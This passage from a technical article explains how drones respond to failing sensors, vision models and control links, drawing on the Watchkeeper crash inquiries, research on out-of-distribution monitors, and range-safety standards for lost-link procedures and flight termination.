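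The error from matching a map does not grow steadily with distance, so a longer flight improves the percentage without making the position more accurate. For a drone that has to find a landing strip, the 22 metres matters more. That was the best result rather than a typical one, and a small battery-powered drone may not have room for a comparable sensor or a way to keep it far enough from the motors.

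### How an autopilot steps down

If no fallback gives a good enough position, the autopilot has to change its objective. PX4's documentation describes a sequence that depends on what the estimator can still estimate and whether a pilot can take over. For a multicopter, the sequence is as follows.

| What the estimator still has | With a pilot on the radio | Without a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Position, height and attitude | Hold position or fly the route | Fly the route |
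| Height and attitude | Altitude mode: stay level at a constant height and drift with the wind | Descend and land without controlling position |
| Attitude only | Stabilised mode: stay level while the pilot controls the throttle | Terminate the flight |

ArduPilot's multicopter software works in a similar way. If the disagreement between its estimator and the sensors stays above a threshold for about a second, the aircraft lands by default. If it no longer has a position estimate, it descends without holding its horizontal position. This is gentler than a crash, but the wind largely determines where the aircraft lands. A quadcopter descending from 100 metres at 1.5 metres a second takes more than a minute to land, and an 8-metre-a-second wind could carry it over 500 metres in that time.

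A fixed-wing aircraft cannot descend vertically. If it loses its position estimate, PX4 can make it circle in a gentle bank for a set time in case the estimate returns. The aircraft drifts downwind as it circles, and if the estimate has not returned when the time runs out, the aircraft has to descend or end the flight.

The column for flight without a pilot matters most for a military drone, because a jammer that blocks satellite signals may also cut the radio link. A drone that loses its link usually flies home, but it cannot do that if it has also lost its position. Planners must therefore choose a response for the combined failure, such as flying a fixed compass heading away from the front line until the satellite signal returns.

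### Two Watchkeepers that crashed on landing

Four Watchkeepers crashed between October 2014 and March 2017, and the resulting service inquiries are among the most detailed public accounts of how military drones respond to bad data. Watchkeeper is highly automated but runs on conventional code. Its crew send commands from a ground station and cannot fly it by hand.

The first crash, of aircraft WK031, happened at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014, according to the government's page for the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016). FlightGlobal reports that the crew did not trust the laser altimeter over a wet runway. They knew that the safety logic would abort the approach if it found a discrepancy in height, so they overrode that check and then selected a master override that disabled every automatic abort. On final approach, the system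 wrongly registered that the aircraft had landed and pitched it into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*.

The crew's worry about the altimeter was reasonable, but their only way of dealing with one doubtful sensor also removed protection against unrelated errors. Lowering the nose is correct once the wheels are on the runway but disastrous when the aircraft is still a few metres up.

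A second aircraft, WK006, crashed at Boscombe Down in November 2015. After it failed twice to land safely, its crew selected the master override, and it hit the runway with its nose 35 degrees down, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). The Defence Safety Authority later described this as the same hazard as in the first crash, arising under different conditions.

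After the first crash, investigators and the manufacturers connected the real flight computer and its software to a simulator, recreated the conditions and reproduced the accident. The authority's later inquiry suggested that testing the landing logic this way beforehand, with different sensor inputs, failures and overrides, might have revealed the hazard. The head of the authority concluded that the army should stop considering Watchkeeper an all-weather aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*.

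### WK042 and the blocked airspeed probes

On 3 February 2017, Thales, which led the Watchkeeper programme, flew WK042 from West Wales Airport to test the aircraft's de-icing system. The aircraft climbed through cloud to 8,800 feet (2,700 metres), then descended through sleet and rain. About 70 minutes after take-off, it stalled and fell into Cardigan Bay.

An airspeed probe, or pitot tube, faces forwards and measures the total pressure of the oncoming air. The flight computer subtracts the static pressure (the pressure of the surrounding air) and calculates the airspeed from the difference. WK042 had two probes of different designs. Each fed two measuring units, so the computer received four readings of total pressure. It compared them with one another and with a reference value calculated from throttle, pitch, engine speed and air density. It rejected any reading that looked wrong and averaged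 the rest.

The four readings came from only two tubes, and both were flying through the same rain. The Defence Safety Authority concluded that moisture had very probably blocked both. The designers had thought a double blockage highly improbable, and the inquiry found no evidence that they had considered how likely it was, how long it could last or what it would do to the aircraft.

Water blocking the pitot tube traps air at the pressure it had when the blockage formed. If the aircraft then climbs, the static pressure falls and the difference between the trapped and static pressures grows, so the calculated airspeed rises even if the aircraft is slowing down. For example, if an aircraft's probes block completely while it is flying at 60 knots at about 900 metres, a climb of 200 feet (61 metres) lowers the static pressure by about 670 pascals. This is more than the 580 pascals that 60 knots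 produces, and the calculated airspeed rises to about 88 knots.

WK042's software responded correctly to a false airspeed reading, which made the problem worse. When the reading seemed too high, the software reduced power and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, so the reading rose further while the true speed fell. When the water shifted or the computer disqualified a reading, the low speed suddenly became apparent. The software then added power and lowered the nose, and the cycle began again. For about ten minutes the aircraft pitched up and down, gaining and losing around 200 feet every 27 seconds.

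A separate protection mode was supposed to prevent a stall by opening the throttle and levelling the nose. It used the same faulty airspeed and an angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) that the faulty airspeed had probably corrupted. As a result, some of its more than 30 activations were unnecessary. In the last cycle, the aircraft slowed below its stall speed of 43 knots while the computer still showed a much higher airspeed, and the protection did not activate.

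The computer detected that something was wrong. It first reported a lost airspeed reading during the climb, and that caution cleared after 14 seconds. By the end, it had disqualified all four readings several times. When that happened, it was programmed to go back to averaging all four, so detecting the fault did not help.

The false airspeed also misled the manufacturers' engineers. The computer calculates wind from airspeed, and the aircraft had recorded the wind jumping from 37 to 53 knots in 27 seconds. The engineers at first suspected that a gust had damaged the aircraft's tail. But weather radar and a Met Office analysis showed no sign of such a gust, and the inquiry concluded that the wind data were also wrong.

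The inquiry named a stall caused by false airspeed as the most likely cause of the loss of control. Searchers never recovered the flight computer, so the inquiry had only the data sent to the ground and could not determine when each probe became blocked. It also thought it highly likely that part of the tail stuck or was damaged in the last few minutes, and could not rule out that this contributed to the loss of control.

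### Airspeed without a probe

WK042's crew could not fall back on flying by power setting and pitch angle, as an onboard pilot would, although the Hermes 450, an earlier army drone of similar size, had allowed manual flight. WK042 therefore needed software that could fly it by power and pitch.

The computer already had an estimate of airspeed that did not depend on the probes. It used this estimate to help check the probes but never to replace their readings, although it did replace failed readings of angle of attack and sideslip with estimates.

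The inquiry panel built its own airspeed estimator and proved the concept on Watchkeeper flight data. The estimator subtracts the wind velocity from the aircraft's velocity over the ground. If the aircraft is flying at 40 knots over the ground into a 20-knot headwind, its airspeed is 60 knots. The estimator works out the wind by comparing ground velocity with compass heading over a short period.

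This method needs satellite navigation, so jamming could disable it just when a probe fails. An estimate from throttle, pitch and engine speed does not need satellite navigation, but it depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and will be wrong if, for example, ice increases the drag. A drone that has to fly in cloud under jamming would be safer with both.

Better probes would also help. Drain holes let water out, and stronger heaters dry more of the tube. But a drain hole also leaks some of the pressure the probe measures, and in a small drone, limited emergency battery power can restrict the choice of heated probes, as it did on Watchkeeper.

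### What earlier flights had already revealed

The Defence Safety Authority found warning signs in data from earlier flights. In July 2012, another Watchkeeper had repeatedly levelled off during a climb. One of its probes was blocked and the other was working, but the blocked probe's readings still distorted the average enough to make the aircraft pitch up and down. The inquiry found no evidence that the computer had disqualified those readings.

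The manufacturers later changed the rules for disqualifying readings. On a flight in January 2016, both probes gave bad readings at different times, and briefly together. The computer rejected many of them but kept some that it should have rejected according to the written description. It kept them because the software contained extra conditions that Thales did not know about. Thales's partner Elbit had designed the aircraft and owned the design. The incomplete description had gone into the safety case, the formal argument that the aircraft was safe to fly.

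According to the inquiry, the engineers who analysed these flights had looked for cases in which the computer rejected bad readings, but not for cases in which it accepted them. This gave them false confidence. A tester can avoid this mistake by listing every reading that should fail the check and confirming that each one did.

Before the crash, the manufacturers had introduced regular purging of the probes and made the heaters switch on automatically at take-off. The inquiry recommended a more robust way of determining airspeed, proper investigation of every warning on a test flight, and simulator tests of the whole system with many more combinations of weather and sensor readings. It accepted that a moving blockage would be hard to imitate. Even so, feeding the computer different false pressures would have tested the rejection rules without risking an aircraft.

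### WK043 and the backup that was not ready

Seven weeks later, on 24 March 2017, WK043 also crashed into Cardigan Bay. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) traced the crash to the flight computer. The aircraft's displayed engine speed had swung between zero and more than 11,000 revolutions a minute, beyond what the engine could physically produce, and investigators at first suspected engine failure but found no conclusive evidence for it. The flight computer has two halves, A and B, each able to fly the aircraft.

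Side A probably lost a fuse or a capacitor, and control passed to side B as designed. But side B was still in standby because it had never received the command to change to flight mode. Neither of its radio links had been connected before take-off. The monitor checked only whether side B was switched on, not whether it could fly.

Two fault codes in the pre-flight test had pointed to this. Side B worked normally when only one of them appeared, but stayed in standby for the whole flight when both did. The crew saw both codes that morning and thought they were acceptable. The same aircraft had made at least 11 flights with both codes in the previous six weeks, all of which ended safely because side A kept working.

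The inquiry recommended more reliable hardware and a check that the inactive side is in the correct mode and able to control the aircraft. The same check makes sense for a spare sensor. A second satellite receiver that has power but has not yet found any satellites will pass a simple self-test but be no use when the first one fails.

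## Loss of vision: when the camera or the recognition model fails

Vision helps a drone navigate and lets it avoid obstacles, choose a landing site and follow a target. The drone can lose these functions if either the camera or the recognition model fails. An airspeed reading is a single number that the flight software can check against a prediction, but a camera image contains millions of pixels, which the model must interpret before the drone can detect an object such as a lorry 80 metres ahead.

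### Three ways to lose vision

The simplest failure is having no image, for example because a cable has come loose or the camera's software has crashed. As with other sensors, the drone can detect missing images with a timer and a frozen image by checking for exact repeats.

A degraded image still arrives but contains less information. Mud may cover part of the lens, low sun may wash out the picture, and darkness or smoke may hide the scene. Software can catch many of these cases by measuring the image's brightness, contrast and number of sharp edges. It can also detect dirt on the lens, because the dirt stays in the same part of the frame while the ground moves past.

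An unfamiliar image is sharp and well lit but unlike anything in the training data. For example, a model trained to recognise lorries from photographs of ordinary traffic may give the wrong answer for a lorry under a camouflage net, even though the camera is working and the image passes every quality check.

In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026) compared the effects of dead cameras and unfamiliar scenes on a simulated ground robot. The robot had two cameras and a lidar, or laser range scanner, and had to cross an arena with 20 obstacles. Two conventional image networks, both trained with missing sensors, reached the goal in 85 and 87 per cent of runs when everything worked. With both cameras dead and the lidar on, they reached it in 45 and 57 per cent. When the cameras worked but the arena had unfamiliar textures, neither network reached the goal in any of 500 runs.

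A likely reason is that training included the zeros a dead camera sends, while an unfamiliar scene produces a normal-looking image that the networks misread. A network modelled on a fruit fly's brain still reached the goal in 58 per cent of runs with the unfamiliar textures and the lidar on, so total failure is not inevitable. The researchers trained each network only once, so another training run might give different figures.

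### Why the model still answers

A typical image classifier calculates a score s for each category it knows, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a model is trained to recognise only lorries, tanks and trees, and is given an image of a combine harvester. If the scores are 6 for lorry, 2 for tank and 1 for tree, the model reports a lorry with 98 per cent confidence. Scores of 1, −3 and −4 give the same result, because the confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. It shows how much better "lorry" fits than "tank" or "tree", so it can be high even when "lorry" fits badly.

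Developers can add a "none of these" category, but the model learns it only from the examples they include. A combine harvester may look unlike any of those examples, so the model may still assign it to one of the other categories.

### Detecting an unfamiliar image

One remedy is to calibrate the model's confidence. Engineers compare it with the model's accuracy on test images and rescale it so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. This helps with ordinary uncertainty, such as a distant or half-hidden lorry, but the calibration may not hold for images unlike the test images.

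Designers can also train several models separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This works well on flight data. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) describes a system that combines 44 rules with a majority vote among five models. In simulated flights, it caught 94 per cent of anomalies across six types of fault, with a false-positive rate of 2.3 per cent. But flight data consist of relatively few numbers, and the laws of physics constrain them. Image models trained on the same photographs may all make the same mistake about a combine harvester, and running five of them takes about five times as much computing power as running one.

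Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an image, or the features the model extracts from it, is from the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested it on aerial photographs. The model classified 98 per cent of familiar images correctly, but only 84 per cent of images from a separate collection with the same categories. When set to a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, six methods for checking one image at a time had false-positive rates of 83 to 88 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for random guessing.

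Comparing a batch of images with the training data worked better, and one statistical test consistently detected the change from only 16 images. A camera taking 30 pictures a second collects 16 in about half a second, but a drone would probably need longer because successive frames are nearly identical. A batch test is better suited to a lasting change, such as the arrival of snow, than to a single strange object.

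The usual measures of these detectors also leave out unfamiliar objects that an object detector ignores altogether, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025). If the object detector misses an unfamiliar mast, the drone has no confidence score to check.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well such monitors predict actual errors. Their model detects the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft, and it was wrong on about 20 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images. The percentages below follow from their results.

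| Monitor | Wrong answers it rejected | Correct answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft within the planned range of positions and angles? | 23% | 20% |
| Are brightness, colour, detail and edges within the usual range? | 20% | 19% |
| Do the model's internal features resemble those behind correct answers? | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal figures in both columns. The position check and the image-quality check were hardly better than chance, and only the check on internal features was clearly better. Together, the monitors still missed half the errors.

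The results on deliberately degraded images varied with the type of damage. The image-quality check rejected every image with heavy noise, which was useful because the model got 82 per cent of them wrong. It rejected 95 per cent of images with the thickest fog, although the model still got 71 per cent of them right. The model failed on 39 per cent of images with moderate frosted-glass blur, and the check caught only about one in six of those failures.

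A different kind of sensor can provide a more independent check. An infrared camera detects heat and works at night, while radar can measure distance through smoke. If the recognition model detects a lorry and the radar detects nothing there, one of them is wrong. But radar rarely shows what an object is, and an enemy can heat a decoy so that it looks like a real target in infrared.

*Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection* (2026) compares pairs of sensors using mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it makes false detections. Colour plus infrared scored 83.4, while colour plus an event camera, which records only changes in brightness, scored 66.3. Combining images can also make a detector more tolerant of poor image quality. In *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial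 Vehicle Detection* (2026), a drone-detection system lost little accuracy when researchers blurred either its visible or its infrared image.

A detector that merges images from two sensors produces only one result, so there is nothing to compare it with. A cross-check requires a separate detector for each sensor, which takes more computing power and produces two results that may differ for harmless reasons.

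### Choosing a confidence threshold

Each method produces a confidence score, and someone has to set the threshold below which the drone stops relying on the model. Suppose a drone makes 1,000 approaches to landing sites chosen by its recognition model, and the model is wrong about 100 of them. The drone aborts an approach whenever the score is below the threshold.

| Threshold | Bad sites it avoids | Bad sites it misses | Good sites it needlessly aborts |
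|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 20 | 184 |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 414 |
| High | 95 | 5 | 625 |

The landing scenario is invented, but the rates come from *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting propeller damage on drones. Its best method had false-alarm rates of 20, 46 and 69 per cent at these three detection rates. A vision monitor would have different rates but the same kind of trade-off.

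Raising the threshold from low to medium avoids 10 bad landings but causes 230 more needless aborts, or 23 for each bad landing avoided. Raising it from medium to high causes 42 more for each. Both changes may be worthwhile if a bad landing could kill someone, but might not be if it would only scratch a cheap quadcopter.

When errors are rare, a larger share of aborts is needless. If the model is wrong about only 10 sites in 1,000, the low threshold produces 8 justified aborts and 202 needless ones. Raising the threshold to medium avoids one more bad landing but adds about 253 aborts. Crews who see that many false alarms may switch the check off, as a Watchkeeper crew did with the drone's automatic aborts before the 2014 crash.

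A strict confidence threshold is more practical if low confidence first makes the drone pause and look from another angle, because a false alarm then delays it by only a few seconds. The drone can then abort only if confidence stays low. This does less to catch confident mistakes, because a model that misclassifies an object from one angle may also misclassify it from the next.

### Training with missing sensors

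A model that combines several sensors can depend heavily on one of them. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested a standard infrared-visible detector on images taken mostly at night in *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection*. Its mean average precision fell from 69.6 to 15.0 without the infrared images, but only to 69.3 without the visible ones. A redesigned detector, trained on single images as well as infrared-visible pairs, scored 55.5 without infrared.

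Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, applied a similar idea to a quadrotor that has to reach a goal without hitting anything. In each simulated training flight, the quadrotor had one to four depth cameras, which measure the distance to objects, mounted at random positions and angles. The software merges their measurements into one picture of the surroundings. A separate map, the validity mask, marks each direction as seen or unseen, so the navigation model can distinguish a blind spot from open space. The model learned by trial and error and received extra reward for flying in directions the cameras covered.

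The researchers then tested the model among 37 simulated obstacles, with and without the sudden loss of one camera in flight.

| Cameras at take-off | Reached the goal, no failure | Reached the goal, one camera lost | Crashed, no failure | Crashed, one camera lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 74% | 9% | 15% |
| 3 | 91% | 85% | 6% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 92% | 4% | 5% |

The remaining flights ran out of time. Drones that started with a single camera reached the goal in 78 per cent of flights, only slightly more often than drones that lost one of their two cameras on the way.

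The researchers also flew a real quadrotor, and in one flight they switched off a forward camera and switched on another that pointed backward. The drone stopped, turned about 180 degrees to point the working camera at the goal, and flew on. It estimated its position from radar and inertial sensors, so it did not lose its position when it lost the camera.

In the simulated failures, the software gave the model a mask that marked the lost camera's directions as unseen. A camera with a muddy lens might keep supplying false distances that the mask marks as valid. The training therefore prepares a drone for failures it has detected, but the drone needs another way to detect them.

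Randomly removing sensor inputs during training can also make a model perform worse. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, trained a two-armed robot on tasks such as folding a towel. After ordinary training, it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts with full vision and 2 of 30 when its images cut out intermittently. When training often removed whichever input the model relied on most, it succeeded in 15 of 30 in both conditions. With random removal, it succeeded in 4 of 30 with full vision, though that version also lacked another adjustment to the training. A team that removes inputs when training a drone should check that the drone still flies as well when all its sensors work.

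### When the drone loses what it is tracking

A drone following a lorry will often lose sight of it behind a tree or building. For the first few seconds, it can predict where the lorry should reappear and keep looking there, but the prediction soon becomes too vague. If the lorry can travel at 10 metres a second in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square metres after one second and 7,900 square metres after five. The larger area is more likely to contain another lorry, which the drone may start following by mistake.

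A timer can limit how long the drone relies on prediction. *Borrowed Eyes* (2026) describes a tiny drone that gets its position from an outside camera. When the camera loses it, the drone coasts on its inertial sensors, and it lands if it receives no position for 4.5 seconds. The longest gap behind an obstruction was 2.8 seconds, so normal interruptions did not trigger a landing. The system also checks for false locks, in which the camera measures the distance to something in front of the drone instead of to the drone itself. One threshold rejected 43 of 89 false locks and only 0.35 per cent of valid frames, a much better trade-off than most of the image monitors achieved.

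When the timer runs out, or the drone is unsure which object it is following, it has four main options:

- **Hold** suits a quadcopter in a safe place with a position estimate that does not depend on the failed camera. A winged drone has to circle instead.
- **Climb** gives a wider view and clears most obstacles, but it may expose the drone to enemy fire or take it into cloud. Doubling the height also halves an object's width in the image, so recognition may get worse.
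- **Return to the operator** can mean sending an image and asking for a decision, which needs a radio link, or flying home. Asking is better when a person could easily settle the question, for example by picking out the right lorry.
- **Break off** is the right choice for an armed drone that can neither confirm its target nor reach the operator. The Pentagon's rule on engagements points the same way.

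Hovering in place until vision returns can fail completely if the drone's location is causing the outage. Zhang and Jiao (2026), in *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, simulated a slow indoor quadrotor that navigates by camera, using two kinds of outage that look identical at first. When images disappeared for eight seconds, the drone completed 93 of 96 flights by hovering and waiting. When they disappeared inside a dark zone, it completed none this way, because it stayed in the zone and its images never returned.

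The proposed solution is for the drone to brake and back up by about half a metre. If the images return, the drone treats the darkness as specific to that location and flies through it. If they don't, it waits and later continues. With this method and a map made before the blackout, the drone completed at least 88 per cent of flights in both conditions. The simulated drone flew at only 0.2 metres a second, and a faster one would need much more room to stop and back out of a smoke cloud.

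A drone also needs room to break off an attack. A fixed-wing drone that dives at 30 metres a second and needs two seconds to pull up must make its final decision at least 60 metres from the target. If its confidence in the target collapses after that, it cannot abort in time. Testers should therefore make the target disappear at several distances, including just before the drone reaches that point.

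### The test images that developers never see

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, use the second to adjust its settings, and share the third with the testers. The fourth, the independent test dataset, must be hidden from the developers and have no examples in common with the others. There is good reason to hide it, because developers can tune a model to any images they see, even without meaning to.

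The independent set has to represent real operations and account for erroneous inputs and both familiar and new conditions. It may mix real and synthetic data. For a model that recognises vehicles, it might include snow, smoke, dirty lenses and types of lorry missing from the training data. The manual says the set should grow over time and suggests measuring how much it differs from the training data and how closely it matches the operational environment. These rules would not yet cover Rehberg and Alexis's navigation model, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

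Two sets of video frames can have no frame in common and still be only weakly independent, because frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture. Dario and colleagues dealt with this by keeping all the images of any one runway in the same group when they divided their development data. A drone tester could likewise reserve whole locations and flights for testing.

The unfamiliar cases in the set are also limited to those the testers thought of. The manual tells them to use existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, but an enemy may do something that no scenario includes. Success on one image also does not guarantee success on a similar one. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) warn in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that small, sometimes undetectable changes in the input can alter the output, and that comprehensive testing is "no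 longer feasible" for many AI components.

A test result applies only to the model tested. According to the manual, repeated training on the same data can produce different models. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives an example with radar images of military vehicles, in which four versions of the same model flagged between 48 and 92 per cent of the same 1,345 images as outliers. If a developer retrains a drone's model, its out-of-distribution monitor may need a new threshold even if the model's accuracy has barely changed.

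In flight, a wrong output from the model can turn the drone towards an obstacle and change everything the camera sees next, whereas stored images stay the same whatever the drone does. Testers can use a dataset to check that confidence falls when smoke appears, but not whether the drone then stops in time. The manual therefore also requires tests of the model inside the complete system, including any effects of compressing it to fit the onboard computer.

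## Loss of the control link and loss of control of the aircraft

In a lost link, such as one caused by a jammed receiver, the operator can no longer command the aircraft, but it may still fly normally. In a loss of control, which a stuck rudder can cause, the aircraft no longer follows any commands, including the plan stored in its own software. A drone whose software cannot determine which lorry to follow can send a picture to its operator, but only while the radio link works.

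Losing the control link can lead to losing control of the aircraft. The Range Commanders Council, which sets common standards for American test ranges, uses the term "undirected flight" for an aircraft that keeps flying under power without responding to its operator. A second definition in its *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) covers a drone that has lost its link and is no longer flying in a predictable or planned way. The safety of a drone with no link therefore depends on its stored plan. The operator may not know at first whether the drone is following that plan, because the display freezes either way, but can find out from radar or a human observer.

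### A lost-link procedure, step by step

Many control links fail without enemy action. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2001), a supplement to an earlier edition of the standard, lists causes such as radio interference, flight beyond the horizon, a failed ground station and an antenna blocked by the aircraft's body.

The table follows a hypothetical fixed-wing drone that loses its link 15 kilometres from home while flying at 20 metres a second. The drone keeps trying to reconnect throughout.

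| Step | What the drone does | Time since the last message |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Continues its task in case the link returns | 10 seconds |
| Climb | Rises from 50 to 200 metres | 1 minute |
| Loiter | Circles while the operator tries another transmitter | 3 minutes |
| Route | Flies home along a stored route | 15½ minutes |
| Hold | Circles near home, where the signal should be strongest | 25½ minutes |
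| End | Lands automatically, or ends the flight if it cannot | 27½ minutes |

The lost-link timer has to be long enough to ignore brief interruptions, such as a wing blocking the antenna during a turn, but the drone keeps flying while it waits. An archived manual from DroneUp, a delivery-drone company, uses a 45-second wait before the aircraft returns home. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 900 metres in that time. If the winch that lowers the parcel is not locked, DroneUp's software waits another 30 seconds for the delivery to finish, then orders the winch to retract. A military drone would need a similar check for a partly released load.

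Climbing helps because radio waves at the usual frequencies travel in nearly straight lines. Over flat ground, the distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly

d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a ground antenna 5 metres up, a drone at 50 metres has a horizon of about 38 kilometres, and at 200 metres it has one of about 67. At 15 kilometres, a hill is a more likely obstacle than the horizon, but climbing helps with both.

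The Naval Postgraduate School's *Range Safety Review Questions For Operating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015), a form for test teams at Camp Roberts in California, gives an example of the later steps. The aircraft flies to an assigned point and holds there for 10 minutes while the crew tries to regain control. It then flies to a designated zone and attempts to land. Teams must state on the form what the autopilot will do on the planned flight, not just what it "can be programmed" to do. Testers need the same information to judge whether the autopilot responded correctly.

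### Where the procedure breaks

An outdated home position can send a working drone to the wrong place. If a drone takes off from a ship moving at 15 knots and loses its link two hours later, its take-off point may be 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) behind the ship. On land, the launch team may have driven away, or another unit may have moved in. The Range Commanders Council supplement therefore includes questions about whether the return point can differ from the take-off point, whether the crew can update it in flight, and what prevents them from entering it wrongly.

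To return home, a drone needs to know its own position as well as the correct home position. The same supplement asks whether the return mode depends on GPS and what happens during a GPS jamming test. A drone that falls back on dead reckoning may get close to home but be unable to find the runway.

The return route can be dangerous even if the drone follows it exactly. A straight line home may cross a town, a mountain higher than the drone's return altitude, or the approach to a civilian airfield. Planners have to check the return route from every part of the flight, since the link can fail at any point.

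The worst case is a lost-link timer that never runs out, because then none of the later steps happen. If the software resets a 10-second timer whenever it receives a valid message, a jammer that lets one message through every nine seconds can make the aircraft almost impossible to control without the timer running out. The timer also fails if a radio modem keeps sending a "connected" signal after the ground station has crashed, or if the link fails in one direction only, so that the operator receives no data but the drone still receives a signal. A better test is whether the drone has recently received enough fresh commands and whether the ground station has confirmed receiving the drone's data.

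Testers should therefore do more than switch off the transmitter. They can weaken the signal gradually, block the link in one direction, delay messages, and freeze the ground software while the ground radio keeps transmitting.

### Geofences and flight termination

A geofence is a software-defined boundary that the drone may not cross. The autopilot repeatedly compares the drone's estimated position with a stored map of the permitted area, which usually includes height limits. Near the boundary, or after crossing it, the drone can warn the operator, hold, turn back, land or cut its engine. The fence needs a margin because an aircraft takes time to stop or turn. The Naval Postgraduate School form specifies a 500-foot (150-metre) buffer on the ground station's map, which a drone at 20 metres a second crosses in less than eight seconds.

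A geofence helps against a bad route or a mistaken command, but much less against a fault in the software that enforces it. If a spoofer shifts the estimated position by 600 metres, the fence in effect moves by the same distance. If the autopilot freezes, the fence may stop working. The *SUAS Airworthiness Assessment Template*, a US Air Force form for small drones, includes a sample entry for an autopilot failure that causes a fly-away. The entry lowers the hazard's probability from "remote" to "improbable" because the autopilot's manufacturer has more than ten years of mature software development. That record is relevant evidence of how likely a failure is, but it would not stop the aircraft if the autopilot failed.

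A flight termination system can provide a second barrier by shutting off the engine, moving the control surfaces to make the aircraft turn or tumble, or opening a parachute. The most independent kind has its own antenna, receiver, processor and power supply, so it can still work when the autopilot and the main radio have failed. Even then, the parts can interfere with one another. For instance, the Range Commanders Council supplement includes the question of whether a propeller that keeps turning could cut the parachute's lines.

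The supplement sets a reliability goal of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence for these systems. Manufacturers support that figure with a design that tolerates any single fault, along with component tests, quality control and a calculated reliability prediction. The supplement also calls for at least 12 decibels of spare signal on the termination link, which is about 16 times the power the receiver needs, or enough to reach roughly four times as far in open air.

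The supplement also gives criteria for when to use the system, such as when all tracking data is lost, when nothing else can keep the aircraft inside its area, or when a drone that has lost its link doesn't fly to its return point. It warns against criteria that would cause a range officer to destroy a healthy aircraft by mistake.

Some termination systems also activate automatically when they lose power or the ground signal. This suits a test range, where destroying an aircraft is better than letting it fly toward a town out of contact. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) includes receivers with a fail-safe that the crew can enable or disable by command. It also covers autonomous termination units, which apply stored rules on board and need no command from the ground.

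Small drones may have room only for a simpler "dead man's switch". The autopilot sends a regular electronic pulse to a separate circuit, which shuts off the motor if the pulse stops. This detects a frozen autopilot, but not one that keeps sending pulses while flying in the wrong direction.

Civilian rules are also moving towards independent flight termination. *Means to terminate flight, requirements, and verification*, a draft from the European standards body CEN, went to a formal vote in April 2026. It covers the independence of the termination system's architecture, how the aircraft descends and how to reduce harm when it lands.

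### What a test range asks before a flight

The 2018 standard, 323-18, is advisory and mainly covers experimental aircraft without an airworthiness certificate. It excludes small drones flying under civil aviation rules. The older supplement contains the detailed questionnaire that the Naval Postgraduate School and the Air Force later adapted. It groups the causes of lost control under seven headings.

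| What fails | Examples of what the range wants to know |
|---|---|
| Command link | How does the aircraft detect the loss, and what does it do if the link never returns? |
| Position | Is there a backup source, and can radar or an observer confirm where the aircraft is? |
| Attitude, heading, height or airspeed | How does the autopilot respond to losing its main source of each? |
| Flight controls | What happens if a control surface or the throttle sticks, and how soon will the operator notice? |
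| Propulsion | Does the aircraft keep enough speed and electrical power for a controlled landing? |
| Electrical power | How long does the backup last, and what if the aircraft is too far away to return? |
| Ground station | If it loses power, do all the flight readings reset to zero? |

Testers need to include the ground equipment, as the last question shows. A station that restarts with an altitude reading of zero could mislead its crew even though the aircraft is flying normally.

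Under the Range Commanders Council standard, a team can meet the limit on danger to people by keeping the aircraft over unpopulated land. Range staff then have to verify that the lost-link routine also keeps it there. The team can instead show that it expects fewer than one casualty per million flight hours. If there is too little data for a calculation, the range commander can accept a qualitative case.

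The supplement gives a formula for the expected number of deaths per flight hour:

C = P × D × A × K × S

P is the number of crashes per flight hour, D is the population density, A is the area in which the falling aircraft would hit someone, and K is the chance that a hit is fatal. S is a factor for shelter, which is 1 if everyone is outdoors. Suppose a drone crashes once in 1,000 hours, flies over land with 10 people per square kilometre, and endangers 50 square metres when it falls. With K and S set to 1, the result is 0.5 deaths per million flight hours, which is within the limit. Over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, the result rises to 50 deaths per million flight hours and exceeds the limit.

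A low crash rate is harder to demonstrate for a new drone. By the supplement's method, 100 hours without a crash support a crash rate of no more than 0.03 per hour at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, even the flight over thinly populated land would cause 15 deaths per million hours. Until the drone has a longer safety record, the team needs empty ground to fly over and a reliable way of keeping the aircraft above it.

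The calculation also uses the population under the planned route. A runaway aircraft may crash somewhere else entirely.

### Runaway aircraft

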